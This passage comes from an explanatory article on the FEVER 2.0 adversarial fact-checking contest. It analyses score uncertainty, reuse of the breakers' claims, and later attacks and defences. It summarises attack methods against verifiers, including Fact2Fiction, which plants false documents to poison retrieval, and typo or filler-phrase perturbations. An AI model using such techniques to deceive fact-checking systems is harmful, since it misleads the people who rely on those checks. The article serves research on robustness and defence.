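This limit applies only to claims with a definite verdict. If annotators missed evidence that settles a NOTENOUGHINFO claim, the label is wrong, and a system that finds the evidence loses credit for a correct answer. The annotators checked claims only against the introductions of Wikipedia pages, so a claim that a musician was born in Seattle can be NOTENOUGHINFO even if his birthplace appears further down his page. Still, missed evidence is unlikely to explain most of the systems' wrong answers on Papelo's NOTENOUGHINFO claims, since nearly all of those claims passed the organisers' check.

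### How much nine claims can prove

In the organisers' table of attack types, the "±" figure after each average fits the standard deviation across the eight systems, which measures how much their scores differed, rather than a margin of error. For CUNLP's multi-hop claims about time, the table gives 8.33 ± 2.08. With 24 claims, these figures fit only if six systems got two claims right, one got one right and one got three right. The systems had similar scores, but 24 claims is still a small sample. Because the systems failed on 98% of the claims that needed evidence, they probably earned most of this credit on the few that didn't.

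For the paraphrase claims, the figure is 0.00 ± 0.0, which looks perfectly certain. A rough confidence interval gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that at least one of the eight systems would earn credit on a new paraphrase claim by TMLab. The chance that no system earns credit on any of nine such claims is

(1 − *p*)⁹

This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

If *p* were higher than 28%, a result as bad as the one in the contest would happen less than 5% of the time. The average FEVER score can't be higher than *p*, the chance that at least one system earns credit on a claim, so a rough 95% interval for the average is 0% to 28%. The top of this range is close to the systems' average on the word-replacement claims, so the paraphrase attack may not have been much more effective than word replacement.

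The calculation assumes that the nine claims were a random, independent sample of the paraphrase claims TMLab could have written. This assumption is generous because the same few people wrote all nine, probably using similar methods. The calculation also assumes that the team's evidence lists are complete.

The interval from 0% to 28% doesn't assume that the eight systems fail independently. Treating the 72 verdicts as separate trials would lower its top to about 4%, but it would require that assumption, and several of the systems share parts. For example, if Athene's page search fails on a claim, DOMLIN and GPLSI fail too, because they reused it.

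The same problem affects comparisons between larger groups. The average FEVER scores for changed dates, word replacement, multi-hop claims, GEM's claims and joined claims all lie between 27% and 39%, on samples of 44 to 130 claims. If the eight systems behaved like a single system, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the multi-hop claims and 14 for GEM's. The true margins are smaller, but how much smaller depends on how often the systems failed on the same claims, and the organisers did not publish the answers needed to calculate this. The order of these five attacks is therefore unreliable.

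There is also no human score to compare with the systems' scores. The organisers checked whether the breakers' claims and labels were right, but they did not report how well people would do at finding the label and evidence when given only a claim. People would probably lose points too, since FEVER's ordinary annotators missed a good deal of evidence even though the annotation tool showed them the relevant page and the pages it linked to.

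Agreement between people also varies with the claims. CFEVER's annotators had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for FEVER's, while TMLab's linguists agreed much less often about GEM's output. Without a human score, it isn't possible to tell how much a better verifier could have improved on the systems' average of about 29%.

### What survives the objections

Brittleness is the best-supported explanation for failures on simple claims, although most of the support comes from the organisers' trial attacks. The word-replacement results also support this explanation. Incomplete evidence can't explain these results, and 71 claims are enough to show that the average score was low. The results lack only the scores on the original claims for comparison.

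The results largely support the organisers' interpretation for multi-hop claims. Systems failed on about nine in ten of the SUPPORTED and REFUTED multi-hop claims, which is too many for chance to explain. Unlisted evidence could account for some of these failures, but systems also chose the wrong label on nearly half of the accepted multi-hop claims in the hidden half.

Finding the facts and combining them are separate problems. After its repair, CUNLP's system found more of the evidence for multi-hop claims but labelled fewer of them correctly. Hidey and colleagues used approximate randomisation to test whether chance could explain these changes. This method repeatedly swaps the two systems' answers at random and counts how often a difference at least as large appears. Both changes were significant at the 5% level.

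The joined claims also give the organisers' view some support, since CUNLP's first system mislabelled most of them despite having the evidence. But that result comes from one system and 59 claims, and a tendency to answer SUPPORTED could explain it equally well.

The systems failed most severely on the size comparisons. Their average score could not have exceeded 16% even if the organisers had accepted any evidence at all. For the score with the listed evidence, the calculation used for the paraphrase claims gives an upper limit of about 8%, based on 38 claims. That limit assumes the claims are independent, which is doubtful because they all came from one template.

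The results also don't show where the systems failed on these claims. A system that found all the evidence but chose the wrong label would score zero, so the zero doesn't establish the complete failure of retrieval that Liu and colleagues inferred from it. The organisers blamed reasoning, but a system that never found the page for Huelva would have had no areas to compare and might have answered NOTENOUGHINFO, which was always wrong for this attack. Running the systems on the same 38 claims with the recorded evidence supplied would separate the two explanations. The organisers used that method on their baselines in the trial attacks but did not report using it on the breakers' claims.

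## Were the claims, the scores and the contest format used again?

Researchers have kept using the breakers' claims, often to test whether a verifier can label them when given the evidence. Hardly anyone but their inventors has used the potency and resilience scores, and the later FEVER contests seem to have had no attack round.

### The public claims

Hugging Face hosts the half of the claims that the organisers released to fixers. Anyone can download it, and the site lists two open licences, CC BY-SA 3.0 and GPL 3.0. The file doesn't contain the hidden half, which was used to decide the contest.

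Each row gives a claim, its label and a pointer to one evidence sentence. The file doesn't include who wrote the claim, the type of attack or whether the organisers judged the claim correct. The file alone is therefore not enough to calculate potency or resilience, or to exclude the claims that the organisers rejected. If the organisers rejected claims at similar rates in both halves, they considered about a fifth of the public claims faulty. Some of those have the wrong label, so even a perfect verifier would score below 100%.

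In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues describe the set as 1,000 claims from the organisers plus some from participants. That can't be right, because Hidey and colleagues counted 501 of their own team's claims in the released half. Subtracting the three teams' claims from the total leaves about 496 for the organisers.

| Source of the claims | Claims in the public file | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUNLP | 501 | 43% |
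| Organisers' rule-based baseline | about 496 | 42% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 101 | 9% |
| TMLab | 76 | 6% |

A score on the whole file is therefore mostly a score on altered FEVER claims. It depends very little on the winning team's claims.

### Later scores on the claims

*Get Your Vitamin C!* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. Where possible, it pairs each edit with two claims that contradict each other, so a verifier has to detect small differences in the evidence. The team also tested its models on the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims from FEVER 2.0 and supplied the recorded evidence, so the models did not have to search for evidence or recognise claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes.

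*ProoFVer* (2021) presents a verifier that writes a proof in natural logic, a kind of inference that works directly on the words of a sentence. Its label accuracy on FEVER 2.0 claims was 82.79%, against a previous best of 82.51% by Schuster and colleagues, probably from the VitaminC paper. On a set of this size, the difference is about three claims at most. ProoFVer's training data also included FEVER 2.0 claims from outside its test set, so it already contained examples of the breakers' methods.

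These scores are far higher than any from 2019, but the task was easier. The nearest earlier figure is the 92.8% from DOMLIN's preliminary experiment on ordinary SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. The adversarial scores are about ten points lower than that, and mislabelled claims may account for part of the gap.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a large language model on 93 of the claims. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which is small for its time. In one test, the model searched only 52 passages, all of them annotated evidence. In another, it searched the full copy of Wikipedia that comes with FEVER.

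| System | Claims | Evidence | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUNLP, first version (2019) | 1,174 | Own search | 44.04 |
| CUNLP, repaired version | 1,174 | Own search | 48.13 |
| Earlier best, credited to Schuster and colleagues (2021) | SUPPORTED and REFUTED only | Supplied | 82.51 |
| ProoFVer (2021) | Presumably the same | Presumably supplied | 82.79 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B (2026) | 93 | Search of 52 passages | 74.2 |
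| Qwen 3.5, 9B (2026) | 93 | Search of all Wikipedia | roughly 45 to 57 |

The last figure is a calculation. Pavlíček and colleagues found that accuracy on their three sets of claims, including FEVER 2.0, fell by 17 to 29 points when the model had to search the full collections.

A model from 2026 may therefore have done only slightly better than CUNLP's system when both had to find their own evidence. This is weak evidence about large language models in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues used a small one on few claims. They had also read errors on FEVER 2.0 claims while writing earlier rules for their system, and warned that the results reflect its behaviour on familiar material.

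The model scored 81.0% on 100 ordinary FEVER claims in the small-store test, about seven points above its FEVER 2.0 score. With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that the adversarial claims were harder for the model.

Most of the loss on full Wikipedia came from NOTENOUGHINFO claims. In 2019, about half of the credit the systems earned on CUNLP's claims had come from that label. The small store had made the label easy to get right, because it held nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 NOTENOUGHINFO claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0. A search of all Wikipedia nearly always finds something, and the model may have treated a related passage as proof.

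More elaborate searching did not help. One method split a claim into linked questions and used the answer to each in the next search, as multi-hop claims require. Its accuracy on the FEVER 2.0 claims was only 51.6% in the small-store test, largely because it failed to finish on 27 of the 93 claims.

The small-store test is close to the experiment that the organisers did not run on the breakers' claims, because across all three sets of claims, a single search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered NOTENOUGHINFO on 34 claims that were SUPPORTED or REFUTED, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the program's checking rules replaced it with NOTENOUGHINFO.

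One FEVER claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the answer to NOTENOUGHINFO, an error that better retrieval would not have prevented.

### What happened to potency and resilience

Liu and colleagues catalogued 53 attacks on fact-checking systems. Of these, 38 alter or invent claims, 13 tamper with evidence and two do both. Their table of claim attacks on FEVER gives a correctness rate and potency for the organisers' three kinds of trial attack and the contest's three qualifying teams, all from 2019, but leaves both columns blank for the later attacks. Thorne, one of the inventors of potency, made the clearest later use of it when he repeated the organisers' comparison in his 2022 thesis.

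Liu and colleagues also use different terms, calling the contest's potency "adjusted potency" and its raw potency "potency". The organisers' WordNet paraphraser has an adjusted potency of 22.32% in the survey, which is the figure to compare with the contest's winning potency of 66.83%. Its 65.64% "potency" there is the raw score.

Even the adjusted figures are not directly comparable. In the survey's table, the organisers' handwritten rules are listed at 56.53%, slightly above CUNLP's 55.79%. The figure for the rules comes from the trial attacks on six systems, while CUNLP's comes from attacks on the contest's eight systems. When the organisers entered a version of their rules in the contest, it scored 49.68%, six points behind CUNLP. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that differences in set-up make a fair comparison difficult and offered their tables as an approximate guide.

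Later researchers mostly measured how much an attack lowered a system's score. For example, rewording FEVER claims in conversational English lowered one system's FEVER score from 62.4% to 43.6%. Unlike potency, this drop measures how much harder the rewriting made the same claims. It doesn't measure how many rewritten claims still deserved their labels, but researchers can check that separately, as Atanasova and colleagues did by hand in 2020.

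Another common measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted claims on which an attack produces the verdict the attacker wanted. It also counts invalid rewrites as successes, the flaw that Cen's experiments exposed. Liu and colleagues noted that studies do not consistently report whether an attack preserves meaning.

Some later attacks use claims that the contest's rules were meant to penalise. FactEval, a 2025 benchmark that Cocarascu, one of the FEVER 2.0 organisers, helped to create, tests language models with 17 kinds of small change to a claim, including typos, shuffled words and a meaningless "and true is true" repeated three times at the end. According to Liu and colleagues, all the models tested were vulnerable. The FEVER 2.0 organisers would have rejected many of these claims as ungrammatical, but a verifier in practical use needs to cope with typos.

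Attacks now usually start from the original FEVER data, since an attacker needs unaltered claims to alter. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses 6,666 FEVER test claims, half true and half false, and excludes NOTENOUGHINFO claims. Some researchers moved away from writing new claims one at a time. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) contrasts the breakers' methods with "universal" attacks that work on most existing claims.

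Researchers who build defences have relied more heavily on the 2019 work. Liu and colleagues found published defences for only 13 of the 53 attacks. Ten of the 13 are attacks on claims, and all ten come from the organisers' trials or CUNLP's entry. Liu and colleagues list CUNLP's own repaired system as a defence for seven of the ten, including the multi-hop claims about time, although it still earned no credit on those. They also describe those claims and the size comparisons as unsolved.

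Two later systems made some progress. CLEVER, from 2023, trains one model on the claim alone and another on the claim and evidence together, then subtracts the first model's prediction from the second's to remove the effect of the claim's wording. It improved BERT's accuracy on the organisers' SUPPORTED and REFUTED trial claims by about ten points. AdMIRaL, which Vlachos co-wrote in 2022, keeps searching until it can construct a proof from the evidence, and it found more of the evidence for CUNLP's multi-hop claims.

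### Contests after 2019

The ACL Anthology lists a *Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification (FEVER)* for every year up to 2026. Its contests moved to more realistic material. FEVEROUS has longer claims than the original FEVER dataset, and its evidence includes tables and lists. AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. It uses evidence from the web and has a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

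The 2026 contest dealt with claims that combine images and text. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports 14 submissions in the development phase, six in the testing phase, and a winning score of 0.5455 by the team HUMAN. A verdict counted only if the system's evidence scored above a threshold, much as the FEVER score requires adequate evidence for a correct label. The summary of the contest mentions no attack phase.

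The later FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC contests appear to have had no attack round, though the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues included the annual FEVER workshops in their search for attacks, and the only contest entries in their catalogue date from 2019. If a later FEVER contest had included an attack round, the catalogue would probably list some entries from it.

In the 2019 overview, Thorne and colleagues wrote that future work would "explore other ways" of making systems robust when they use untrusted real-world sources. They did not say whether there would be another attack round or explain why the format might have ended.

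Outside the contests, a 2025 attack called Fact2Fiction succeeded against InFact, the winner of the first AVeriTeC contest, and another system. Both systems break a claim into smaller questions. Fact2Fiction does the same, chooses a misleading answer to each question, and plants false documents that support those answers. It leaves the claim unchanged, so the attacker doesn't risk changing its correct label.

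CheckThat!, a separate series of fact-checking contests, included an attack task in 2024 on how well credibility-assessment programs withstand adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues left it out of their survey because it involved classifying texts without the full process of checking a claim. Unlike FEVER 2.0, it therefore did not test the search for evidence.

CheckThat! did not include the attack task among its four tasks in 2025 or its three in 2026. The 2026 tasks, described by Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, are finding the sources of scientific claims, checking claims about numbers and time, and writing complete fact-checking articles. CUNLP and NbAuzDrLqg had used numbers and time to make verifiers fail.

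ANLI, a natural language inference dataset that appeared in 2020, came closer to repeating the cycle of attack and repair. Schuster and colleagues used it as another test for their models. In each of its three rounds, crowdworkers wrote examples to fool a newly trained model. They could therefore attack models trained after earlier attacks, which no breaker in FEVER 2.0 could do.
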